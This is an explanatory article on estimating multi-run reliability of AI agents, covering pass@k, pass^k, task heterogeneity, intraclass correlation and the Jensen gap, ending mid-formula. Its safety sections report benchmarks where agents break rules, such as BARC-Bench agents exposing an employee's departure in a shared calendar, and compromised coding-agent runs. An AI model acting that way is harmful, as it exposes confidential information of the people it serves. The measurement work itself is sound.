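# Task heterogeneity and correlated failures in multi-trial reliability estimates for AI agents

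## Repeated trials and the numbers reported for AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running code, sending messages or changing records, and using the results to choose its next step. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and handle office work. Most published evaluations summarize an agent's performance with one average, the share of its runs that succeed, and safety evaluations often report the share of runs in which the agent does something prohibited. But people who rely on an agent usually care about the outcome of many runs together, such as whether a recurring job will succeed every time this month or whether the agent will leak a confidential file at least once this year. These multi-trial probabilities depend on the average, on how much the chance of success varies from task to task, and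 on whether runs tend to fail together.

### Agents, tasks, runs and graders

Anthropic's developer guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the usual definitions. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and criteria for success. A run, or trial, is one complete attempt at a task. A grader scores the run and may be a program, a language model or a person. An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, called the harness or scaffold, which gives the model its instructions, executes the actions it requests and returns the results.

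The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. In each task, an agent must fix a reported fault in a real software project, and automated tests check the repair. Devstral-2, one of the three models, solved 63.5% of the tasks in one harness and 34.9% in another.

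*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tests agents on 50 jobs in two simulated banks. Programs check the recorded transactions, a language model judges the remaining requirements, and a run earns a full pass only if it meets every requirement. A second language model graded the same runs and agreed with the first on about 98% of the full-pass verdicts. Errors on that scale barely change an average pass rate, but they have a larger effect on the share of tasks an agent passes on every run. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of good runs, independently each time, a flawless agent will appear to fail at least once in five runs on about 10% of tasks.

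### Why the same agent succeeds and fails on the same task

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how such a draw can lead to a different outcome. The harness interprets the model's text as an action, and the result of that action becomes part of the input to the next step. Given the same customer message, a support agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third, so the runs continue with different information.

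An agent can give different results on the same task even with random sampling turned off. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely one. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times over all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. At temperature 0, the share of tasks Qwen3-32B solved still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across the ten passes. The researchers attribute this variation to rounding in the arithmetic and to how servers split up work and batch requests. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

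Results also vary with the computing environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a coding benchmark on which as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The same model in the same harness scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous memory and processor limits than under the tightest.

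How much an agent's results vary between runs depends on the task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in business software, describes an expense task on which one model, Doubao, scored only 0.10 in all three of its runs. On another task, three runs of a single model ended very differently.

### The per-task probability and the pooled rate

The per-task probability, p, is the chance that a fresh run of a given task succeeds, with the agent and its setup held fixed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats p as a fixed but unknown number. Repeated runs can only estimate it. Five successes in five runs do not show that p is 1, because an agent with p = 0.9 succeeds in all five runs 59% of the time.

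The pooled rate is the average over all tasks and runs. When it counts successes, it is also called pass@1. It depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on one task and 0.8 on another. If the easier task makes up a quarter of the work, the pooled rate is 35%. If it made up three quarters, the rate would be 65%, with no change in the agent.

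A small invented example shows what the average leaves out. An agent attempts four tasks five times each:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 of 5 |
| B | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 of 5 |
| C | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | 2 of 5 |
| D | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 5 |

Twelve of the 20 runs succeed, so the pooled rate is 60%. The agent passes two of the four tasks (50%) every time and three (75%) at least once. Another agent that passes three out of five runs on every task would also have a pooled rate of 60%, but it would pass 0% of tasks every time and 100% at least once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes accuracy scores in general because they cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain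 tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

Current models with similar overall pass rates can differ in how consistently they pass individual tasks. On the 25 single-turn tasks in Bank-World, with eight runs per task, Gemini 4 Argon earned a full pass in 38.5% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 42.0%. Opus passed six tasks in all eight runs. Gemini passed no task in all eight, although it passed more tasks at least once (19 against 17). A bank that compared only the pooled rates would see a gap of 3.5 points and miss this difference in consistency.

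### pass@k and pass^k

Two other metrics, pass@k and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), describe k runs of the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. If runs of a task are independent, a task with success probability p contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k and p^k to pass^k. When k = 1, both equal the pooled rate. As k grows, pass@k never decreases and pass^k never increases.

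The metric pass@k comes from research on programs that write code. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode into working programs. Its success rate rose from 25.6% with its top guess alone to 44.7% when it could search through alternatives, compiling up to 100 candidates. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited pass@k to that group and made it a standard measure. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. Their paper shows three of the problems, on which a single sample passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even for the hardest of the three, the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 samples is about 39%.

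Such a measure makes sense when something can pick out the good answer, as unit tests do for code. Chen and colleagues noted that it is less suitable for an autocomplete tool, which has no tests to run and is meant to show its user a single suggestion.

The same difficulty is worse in customer service, because a wrong refund has already gone out by the time anyone checks it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for this setting, to measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task. Agents served simulated retail and airline customers under a written company policy, and the grader compared the final state of the database with the one correct outcome. Every run of a task used the same customer instructions and starting database, so only sampling from the two language models, agent and customer, could change the conversation. GPT-4o, then the best model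 on the benchmark, succeeded in about 61% of retail runs, but its pass^8 was under 25%.

That result is now old, but the measures still differ widely. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use in real-world product settings, the leading model, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8% over three runs per task, with a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%. All three figures correctly describe the same runs. Pass@3 is the relevant figure for someone who can check the results and discard the bad ones, the average for someone who will run each task once, and pass^3 for someone who needs the same job done properly every time.

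### The same measures for rule-breaking

Safety is naturally measured by a task's violation probability, v, the chance that a new run includes something the agent must not do. If runs are independent, the chance that k runs are all clean is (1 − v)^k, and the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − v)^k. If v = 0.01, a single run will probably be clean, but the chance of at least one violation in 100 runs is 63%. The average of (1 − v)^k over tasks is pass^k with success defined as a clean run.

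*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses pass^k in this way. The team gave agents 110 harmless office requests that an agent could carry out in a harmful way. For example, an agent asked to book a meeting about an employee's departure could reveal the departure in a shared calendar. A run counts as clean if the agent finishes the job safely or stops to ask. GPT-6 Astra stayed clean in all five runs on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. The team selected tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had usually acted unsafely, so these are rates for hard cases.

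Li and colleagues also computed the safety counterpart of pass@k, the share of tasks with at least one clean run in five. DeepSeek (51.8%) overtakes Gemini (46.4%) on this measure. The reversal is a good reason to keep pass@k out of safety claims, because a clean run doesn't undo the harm from another run, such as a calendar entry that the whole company has already read.

Other benchmarks count bad outcomes directly. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports Fail@k, the share of test configurations in which at least one of k runs ends in an unsafe completion. Fail@k rises with k for every model. Extra runs can only raise it or leave it unchanged, so the useful information is how fast it rises. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, the share of task and harness combinations with at least one compromised run was 46.0% for one run, 51.0% for two, 53.4% for three and 55.0% for four.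 The share rose slowly because the same combinations kept failing. In combinations with at least one compromised run, about 84% of the runs were compromised.

### Three meanings of "k trials"

The phrase "k trials" can describe three situations, and a probability that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

An agent may repeat the same task k times. This is roughly what happens when it reconciles the same two ledgers every night, or when an attacker keeps sending it the same request. The task's difficulty stays the same from run to run, so pass^k applies.

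An agent may also attempt k different tasks, once each. If runs do not affect one another, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of the tasks' separate success probabilities. If each task is also drawn independently at random from a large pool, the overall chance is the pooled success rate raised to the power k, however unequal the tasks are. In the invented example above, taking the observed shares as the true probabilities, two random tasks both succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. One random task attempted twice succeeds both times with probability 54%, because half the time it is task A or B.

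Finally, k copies of one agent may run at the same time for different people. The copies share a model, and often a harness, instructions and a cloud service. If 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of a violation on a given day, they will average ten violations a day. That average could come from about ten violations every day, or from 99 days without any and one day on which all 1,000 copies fail together.

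Serving many users does not fit neatly into any one of these. Yao and colleagues wanted agents to treat different kinds of customers with the same request consistently, but their pass^k metric uses repeated trials with the same customer instructions. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) varied the simulated customer's personality while keeping the task the same, and found pass rates of 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. The experiment had only 19 simulations over five tasks, but it illustrates why eight customers with the same request may be more like eight different tasks than eight runs of one task.

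### Conditional independence and the power formula

One shortcut for estimating the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs is to raise its pooled success rate to the power k. Anthropic's guide for developers gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate per trial, which has a probability of 0.75³, or about 42%, of succeeding three times in a row. This calculation is correct for a single task with p = 0.75. Applying it to a whole set of tasks requires assuming that every task has the same success probability and that the runs are independent.

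Two bent coins illustrate what independence means here. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose someone picks one at random and tosses it twice. Each toss on its own has a 50% chance of heads, so if the tosses were independent, both would come up heads 25% of the time. The actual figure is 41%, the average of 0.9² and 0.1², because a head on the first toss is evidence that this is the 90% coin, which makes a second head more likely. To someone who already knows which coin it is, the first toss gives no information about the second, so the tosses are conditionally independent given the coin.

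Tasks correspond to the coins and runs to the tosses. The formula p^k for a single task requires only conditional independence, which means that once the task, agent and setup are fixed, the result of one run must not help predict the result of another. Rupawalla treats the pass^k figures in Bank-World as forecasts for new runs only under this condition. The condition can fail when runs share the same circumstances. Anthropic's engineers noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates drifted with the time of day, probably because traffic slowed the model's responses. Runs launched in the same busy hour then share a cause of failure, and they are independent only if the hour is held fixed along with the task.

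Raising a pooled success rate to the power k also requires every task to have the same success rate. The agent in the table has a pooled rate of 60%, which gives an estimate of about 8% (0.6⁵) for the share of tasks passed on all five trials, but the agent passed half of its tasks on all five.

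## Why the average success rate raised to the power k is wrong

If tasks differ in success probability and their runs are conditionally independent, the power formula always underestimates pass^k, as it did for the agent in the table above. The matching formula overestimates pass@k. The error is zero if all tasks have the same success probability, and very large if an agent nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others.

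### Proof of the inequality

Let μ stand for the pooled rate, the average of p over tasks. The power formula gives μ^k, while pass^k is the average of p^k. When k is at least 2, the graph of p^k bends upward as p goes from 0 to 1, so the curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines. The tangent at p = μ gives an inequality that holds for every task:

p^k ≥ μ^k + kμ^(k−1) × (p − μ)

Averaging both sides over tasks removes the last term, because p − μ averages to zero. What remains is

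mean of p^k ≥ μ^k

The curve touches the tangent only at p = μ, so the two sides are equal only if every task has the same success probability.

If p is a task's success probability and μ is the mean of p across tasks, the mean of p^k is at least μ^k. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, and the difference between the two quantities is called the Jensen gap. The same argument applies to the failure probability, 1 − p. The mean of (1 − p)^k is at least (1 − μ)^k, so pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − μ)^k.

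*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves both inequalities for AI agents in a more general form, where p may depend on anything the k runs share, such as the prompt template or the task's difficulty. It proposes using the gap between measured pass^k and the power formula as a quick test for hidden correlation between runs. But if a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty, a gap is expected even when the infrastructure works correctly and every run is independent given its task. A large gap on such a benchmark is a reason to look at the individual tasks before concluding that the runs share a fault.

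Since p^k is never larger than p, pass^k also cannot exceed μ. An agent with a pooled rate of 70% can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 5.8% to 70%, depending only on how its successes are spread over tasks.

Even a modest spread matters once k is large. When the task probabilities lie fairly close to their average, pass^k is roughly

μ^k × (1 + ½k(k − 1) × Var(p)/μ²)

where Var(p) is the variance of p across tasks. Suppose half of the tasks have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.6. For two runs the power formula gives 49% and the true figure is 50%, a difference few people would notice. For eight runs it gives 5.8% and the true figure is 9.2%, which is 60% higher. The approximation puts the excess at 57%.

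### The gap at k = 2 and the correlation between runs

For two runs, the Jensen gap is exactly Var(p), because the variance of p equals the mean of p² minus μ². In the bent-coin example, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.16, which is the difference between the true 41% and the 25% that independence would give. The true pass@2 is lower than the formula 1 − (1 − μ)² gives by the same amount.

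The variance also determines how strongly two runs of one task resemble each other. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, pick a task at random and run it twice. Each score has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ). Both runs succeed with a probability equal to the mean of p², so the covariance of the two scores is the mean of p² minus μ², which is again Var(p). Milletarì and Kundu derive this covariance and stress that it comes entirely from the shared task, since the runs are independent once the task is known. Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single score gives the correlation, the intraclass correlation or ICC:

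ρ = Var(p) / (μ(1 − μ))

The denominator is the sum of Var(p), the variation between tasks, and the mean of p(1 − p), the variation between runs of the same task. So ρ is also the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, which is how *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines the ICC for agent benchmarks. ρ is 0 when all tasks have the same probability and 1 when the agent is certain to succeed or fail on each task. As that paper notes, the value reflects both the difficulty of the tasks and the consistency of the agent. It does not measure how good the agent is, since an agent that always fails on the same 95% of its tasks and always succeeds on the rest has an ICC of 1.

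If the ICC is ρ and an agent succeeds on a randomly chosen task, the chance that a second run of that task also succeeds is μ + ρ(1 − μ). If the first run fails, the chance that a retry succeeds is μ(1 − ρ). With μ = 0.70 and ρ = 0.5, these chances are 85% and 35%. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, used the lower chance of success after a failure to design a method for problems whose answers a program can check. Because a failed problem is probably hard, their method moves it to the back of the queue and tries the next one. They proved that, for a large pool of problems, switching after every attempt solves the most problems per attempt on average, whatever the distribution of difficulty.

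### One average of 70% and four spreads

The table shows four agents, all with a pooled rate of 70%.

| Success probabilities across tasks | ICC | pass^2 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every task | 0 | 49.0% | 5.8% | 99.99% |
| 0.95 on half, 0.45 on half | 0.30 | 55.3% | 33.3% | 99.6% |
| Beta(0.7, 0.3) distribution | 0.50 | 59.5% | 40.8% | 92.3% |
| 1 on 70%, 0 on 30% | 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

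The power formula is correct only for the agent whose tasks all have the same success rate. When half of the tasks have a success rate of 0.95 and half have 0.45, the probability of passing all eight runs is 66.3% for a task from the easier half and 0.2% for one from the harder half. The average is 33.3%, and almost all of it comes from the easier half.

The beta distribution is a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, fix its shape, and its mean is α/(α + β). When both are below 1, the distribution is bimodal, with most tasks close to 0 or to 1. It is popular for this kind of problem partly because the mean of p^k has a simple formula:

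mean of p^k = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For Beta(0.7, 0.3) and k = 8, the product is 0.7/1 × 1.7/2 × 2.7/3 × … × 7.7/8, or 40.8%. Each factor is the chance that a run succeeds given that all earlier runs of the same task did. That chance rises from 70% for the first run to 85% for the second, 90% for the third and 96% for the eighth, because a task with a long record of success is very likely an easy one. The power formula uses 70% for all eight runs. The ICC of a beta distribution is 1/(α + β + 1), which is 0.5 here. Swapping α and β in the product and subtracting the result from 1 gives pass@k.

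The mean success rate and the ICC together determine pass^2, but not pass^8. The following four cases all have a mean of 0.70 and an ICC of 0.30. Pass^8 is 33.3% for the agent with tasks at 0.95 and 0.45, and 27.3% if the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution. It is 41.2% if the agent always succeeds on about 41% of tasks and has a success rate near 0.49 on the others, and 13.4% if it never succeeds on about 11% of tasks and has a success rate near 0.79 on the others. Pass^8 depends heavily on how many tasks have success rates close to 1, which the mean and ICC do not determine.

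The first agent benchmark to report pass^k, by Yao and colleagues, shows the error. GPT-4o's average success rate on the retail tasks was 61%, so the power formula gives a pass^8 of 1.9% (0.61^8), far below the measured figure.

### What happens as k grows

Anthropic tells developers that by k = 10, pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. This is roughly right for a single task with a 75% success rate, where pass^10 is 5.6%. Anthropic notes in the same passage that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. If half the tasks in a set have each of these rates, the average success rate is 70% and pass^10 is 17.5%, whereas raising 70% to the tenth power gives only 2.8%.

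As k grows, pass^k for a set of tasks levels off at the share of tasks on which the agent never fails. This is because p^k, where p is the agent's success rate on a task, shrinks to zero if p is below 1 and stays at 1 if p equals 1. Similarly, pass@k levels off at the share of tasks on which the agent can succeed at all. A pass^k curve that looks flat may still drop much further, however. If p = 0.999, the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding in all of 100 runs, but only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of succeeding in all of 10,000.

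If no task has a success rate of 1, how pass^k falls as k grows depends on how many tasks have rates close to 1. With half of the tasks at 0.95 and half at 0.45, pass^k eventually falls exponentially, in proportion to 0.95^k, and reaches 0.3% at k = 100. With many tasks spread out just below 1, it falls much more slowly, as a power of k.

To see why, write q = 1 − p for a task's failure probability, and suppose that the density of tasks near q = 0 is approximately c × q^(b−1), for some positive constants b and c. Meir and colleagues give a short derivation for pass@k, and exchanging success and failure turns it into one for pass^k. Substitute q = z/k in the average of (1 − q)^k. For large k, (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z), and the density and the change of variable together contribute a factor of k^(−b). The remaining integral is the gamma function, Γ(b), so that

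pass^k ≈ c × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Informally, the tasks with no failures after k runs are mostly those with a failure probability below about 1/k, and the share of such tasks shrinks in proportion to k^(−b).

For a beta distribution, b is the second parameter, β. With Beta(0.7, 0.3), each doubling of k therefore reduces pass^k by only about 19%. Pass^k is still 19.3% at k = 100 and 9.7% at k = 1,000. At k = 100, the power formula gives 0.7^100, or about 3 in 10 quadrillion.

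Researchers had found that when language models attempted many problems repeatedly, the negative logarithm of pass@k (close to the share of problems still unsolved, once that share is small) fell as a power of k. This was puzzling, because on any single problem the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially with k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the exponential fall on each problem, using records of a family of small models on 128 mathematics problems. It then proved that the average across problems follows a power law if the density of success probabilities near zero does and, under mild conditions, only if it does. For pass^k, the corresponding condition concerns tasks with success probabilities just below 1. A slow decline in pass^k is therefore evidence about the tasks the agent does best, but little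 evidence about most of its tasks.

This slow decline can make the average number of runs until an agent's first failure misleading. If p = 0.70 on every task, the first failure comes on average at run 3.3. Under Beta(0.7, 0.3), slightly more than half of the tasks have failed by the fourth run, yet the average is infinite because the agent has extremely long streaks of successes on tasks it almost never fails. Meir and colleagues proved the corresponding result for first successes. The mean number of attempts needed to solve a problem is infinite when the exponent of the power law is below 1, which they describe as the more common case for language models. The average number of runs until the first failure is finite for any finite list of tasks that each have some chance of failure, but a few of the most reliable tasks can still dominate it.

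### A 1% violation rate over 100 runs

The same calculation applies to rule-breaking if a run without a violation counts as a success. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of all runs, and it will run each task 100 times. If every task carries the same 1% risk, the probability that a task stays clean through all 100 runs is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. If 1% of tasks always lead to a violation and the others never do, 99% of tasks stay clean however many times the agent runs them. If the risk is instead 10% on a tenth of the tasks and zero on the rest, about 90% of tasks stay clean through all 100 runs.

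All three cases average one violation per task over the 100 runs, but they differ in how many tasks have violations. With equal risk, 63.4% of tasks have at least one. With the risk concentrated in 1% of tasks, each of those tasks has 100 violations and the rest have none. Blocking that 1% would prevent every violation, whereas an agent with equal risk everywhere has no particular task to block.

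For repeated tasks, the power formula overstates the share of tasks that will ever produce a violation. This can mislead people who design tests, even if the error seems cautious. With a budget of 100 runs, if every task has the 1% risk, the test finds no violation 36.6% of the time, however the developers divide the runs among tasks. If instead 1% of tasks always produce a violation and the rest never do, running 100 different tasks once each also finds none 36.6% of the time. Running ten tasks ten times each finds none 90.4% of the time, because repeating a safe task can't reveal a violation.

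Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use separate measures for these two kinds of risk. They start from the probability that a given query makes a language model show some unwanted behavior. Their "aggregate risk" is the chance that at least one of n queries, each tried once, produces it:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues define "behavior frequency" as the share of queries whose probability of producing the behavior is above a chosen threshold. Suppose that either every query has a 1% risk, or 1% of queries always produce the behavior and the rest never do. Over 100 new queries, the average aggregate risk is 63.4% in both cases. With a threshold of 50%, however, the behavior frequency is zero in the first case and 1% in the second. They point out that aggregate risk can be high even when every query looks nearly harmless,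 because small probabilities accumulate over many queries.

### The same task again or a new one

The power formula is exactly right for tasks drawn independently from a large pool and run once each. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the average of p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ is μ^k. An operator might therefore object that customers rarely send the same task eight times. A coding agent that works through newly reported faults, for example, sees a different one each time. The objection is sound if the operator's tasks really are new and unrelated. The size of the formula's error depends on how often a user comes back to a task.

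Many users repeat a task several times before moving on to another. Meir and colleagues give an exact formula for a model that switches to a new problem after every τ attempts. Exchanging success and failure in that formula gives the probability that a user who runs each task τ times gets through k runs without a failure, which is (mean of p^τ)^(k/τ) when τ divides k. The table shows this probability for eight runs by the four agents with a pooled rate of 70%.

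| Success probabilities across tasks | 8 tasks, once each | 4 tasks, twice each | 2 tasks, 4 times each | 1 task, 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every task | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.95 on half, 0.45 on half | 5.8% | 9.3% | 18.3% | 33.3% |
| Beta(0.7, 0.3) distribution | 5.8% | 12.5% | 24.5% | 40.8% |
| 1 on 70%, 0 on 30% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 49.0% | 70.0% |

Other users each have their own mix of work. An accountant may mostly send an agent invoices and a lawyer mostly contracts, with no task ever repeated exactly. Let m be the average success probability over one user's mix. If each new task is an independent draw from that mix, the user's chance of k successes in a row is m^k, and the figure for the whole population is the average of m^k over users. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at least μ^k, the power formula's estimate, because m varies between users. Jensen's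 inequality also implies that each user's m^k is at most the average of p^k over their mix, because p varies between tasks, so the population figure is at most pass^k.

For example, suppose an agent's success probability is 0.95 on half of all tasks (easy) and 0.45 on the other half (hard). Half of the users send 80% easy tasks and 20% hard ones, and the other half do the reverse, so the average success probability is 0.85 for the first group and 0.55 for the second. Over eight tasks, 14.0% of users see no failure. The power formula gives 5.8%, and repeating a single task chosen at random gives 33.3%. The 14.0% is an average across users and matches neither group, since the chance of seeing no failure is 27.2% for a user with mostly easy tasks and 0.8% for one with mostly hard tasks.

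The power formula commonly errs the other way, overestimating reliability, when a fixed set of different jobs must each succeed once. A month-end closing, for example, may consist of the same eight jobs every month. The chance of a perfect month is the product of the eight probabilities, which is always smaller than their average raised to the eighth power if the probabilities are unequal. With four jobs at 0.95 and four at 0.45, the chance is 3.3%, below the 5.8% that the average suggests. If any job has no chance of success, the product is zero. The average is the wrong input here because the jobs are known in advance rather than drawn at random.

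### A single-task formula applied to a pooled rate

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) shows how easily a formula that is correct for one task can be applied to a whole set of tasks. The paper tests ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, with three runs per task. The tasks fall into four length categories, from those that take a person up to five minutes to those that take two hours or more. The paper defines pass^k for one model and one task, so it correctly equates pass^k with p^k when runs are independent.

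Later in the paper, they also raise a success rate to a power to predict how success falls as tasks get longer. Qwen3 30B succeeded in 75.8% of its runs on short tasks. Treating a long task as about four short ones in sequence, they predict a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, on long tasks. The measured rate was 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, they square a short-task rate of 53.5% to predict 28.6% on medium tasks, but the measured rate was 12.1%. They conclude that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent, and attribute this to errors being correlated from step to step.

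The exponent in these predictions counts parts of a longer task instead of repeated runs, but the algebra is the same. The 75.8% success rate is an average over 99 different short tasks, so the prediction of 33.0% is right if the four parts of a long task are as unrelated as four short tasks drawn at random. Parts of one task are probably similar in difficulty. If they are, the prediction should be the mean of p⁴, which can be anywhere from 33.0% to 75.8% when the mean of p is 75.8%. A prediction above 33.0% would be even further from the measured 22.2%.

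This also counts against their explanation. If a long task succeeds only when every part does, and each part has the same success rate as a short task, then a shared cause of failure raises the chance that all parts succeed. It therefore cannot push the result below 33.0%. Pass^k exceeds μ^k for the same reason when trials share a task. The shortfall more likely arises because the parts of long tasks are harder than short tasks, because agents do worse as a run goes on, or because "four times as long" understates the amount of work.

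## How unequal tasks are in measured agent runs

The error in the power formula depends on how much success probabilities differ between tasks, and measuring that requires running the same tasks repeatedly. The measured differences vary widely between models. On one benchmark of business tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the same result in all 20 runs on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3, with almost the same average, did so on only a fifth.

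### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

That benchmark is Thinkingbox, which Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. An agent handles requests at five invented companies: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, an online bank and a consultancy. It talks with a user simulated by a small language model and uses software tools to change company records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state, and the run fails if any change is missing, wrong or unrequested. On 30 of the 507 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times from the same starting records, for 10,140 runs per model.

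The table gives results for eight of the models. The middle columns count tasks by how many of the 20 runs succeeded.

| Model | Pooled rate | Published pass^20 | 0 of 20 | 1 to 19 | 20 of 20 | Approximate ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 22.00% | 67 | 358 | 82 | 0.57 |
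| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 0.85 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 54 | 415 | 38 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 15.53% | 222 | 215 | 70 | 0.73 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.38% | 0.72% | 274 | 233 | 0 | 0.48 |

The pooled pass rates of Astra and Kimi differ by less than one percentage point, well within the statistical error. But Astra passed 231 tasks every time, compared with 68 for Kimi. Astra passed 360 tasks at least once, compared with 476 for Kimi, so retries help Kimi much more.

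Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 trials on 241 tasks in one run of the benchmark. The power formula gives it a pass^20 of 0.03% (0.665^20), which would produce about one such task in seven runs of the whole benchmark.

Li, Ko and colleagues label their pass^20 figures as plug-in estimates, which raise each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power and average the results. A task with 19 successes in 20 therefore counts as 0.36 of a success, and the method tends to overestimate pass^20. Astra's figure is 46.89%, for example, but it passed only 45.6% of tasks all 20 times. The figure for Opus, however, is exactly 241 divided by 507. A plug-in estimate could equal that only if Opus had passed none of its other tasks more than 14 times, so this figure is almost certainly the plain share of tasks with 20 successes. The true plug-in estimate for Opus would be higher, and its gap with Astra is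 probably somewhat wider than the published one.

The paper does not report ICCs, but they can be estimated from its standard errors. Multiplying the standard error of a pooled rate by the square root of 507 gives the standard deviation of the tasks' observed pass rates. Squaring this gives their variance, and subtracting the noise from having only 20 runs per task leaves an estimate of Var(p). Dividing that by μ(1 − μ) gives the ICC, which is 0.207/0.243, or about 0.85, for Astra and 0.115/0.245, or about 0.47, for Kimi. Two runs of the same task therefore end differently about 7% of the time with Astra and 26% of the time with Kimi.

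A beta distribution with the same mean and ICC as the data closely matches the shares of tasks that pass every run or none. For Astra, it predicts that 46% of tasks will pass all 20 runs and 30% will pass none. The observed shares are 46% and 29%. For Kimi, it predicts 16% and 7%, and the observed shares are 13% and 6%. The fit is slightly worse for Kimi, but for both models a beta distribution fits far better than a single success rate for all tasks.

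Some of the inequality comes from the kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of retail runs and 8.3% of car-insurance runs, and differences between the five companies account for about a quarter of the variance between its tasks. For Astra they account for only about 3%, so knowing which company a task came from would help very little in predicting whether Astra could do it.

### Agreement between runs in METR's data

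METR, an organization that tests AI agents, has published run-by-run results for a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It also records how long each task takes a skilled person, and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, one model's runs of one task all succeeded or all failed, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), as reported in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets would still have agreed, because a few runs of an easy or very hard task often end the same way by chance. Unequal tasks would explain the excess, although runs launched in the same batch may also share causes of failure.

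Zhao also reports a result from Merlet Echavarría's *The reliability gap* (2026), which measured how much the horizon shrinks when four runs must all succeed. Averaged across models, the horizon was 2.33 times shorter in METR's first data release and 2.39 times shorter in the second. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the four-run horizon would be the length at which a single run succeeds 84% of the time, because 0.84^4 is about 0.5. Zhao's success curves, fitted to the first release, would then give a horizon 4.8 times shorter for o3 and 4.5 times shorter for GPT-5. If every task either always or never succeeded, the horizon would not change. The measured averages lie between these extremes, so tasks that take people the same time differ considerably in difficulty for the same agent.

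Zhao uses the same data to ask how the risk of failure builds up during a task. In Zhao's model, a task that takes a person time t has success probability

p = e^(−Z × H(t))

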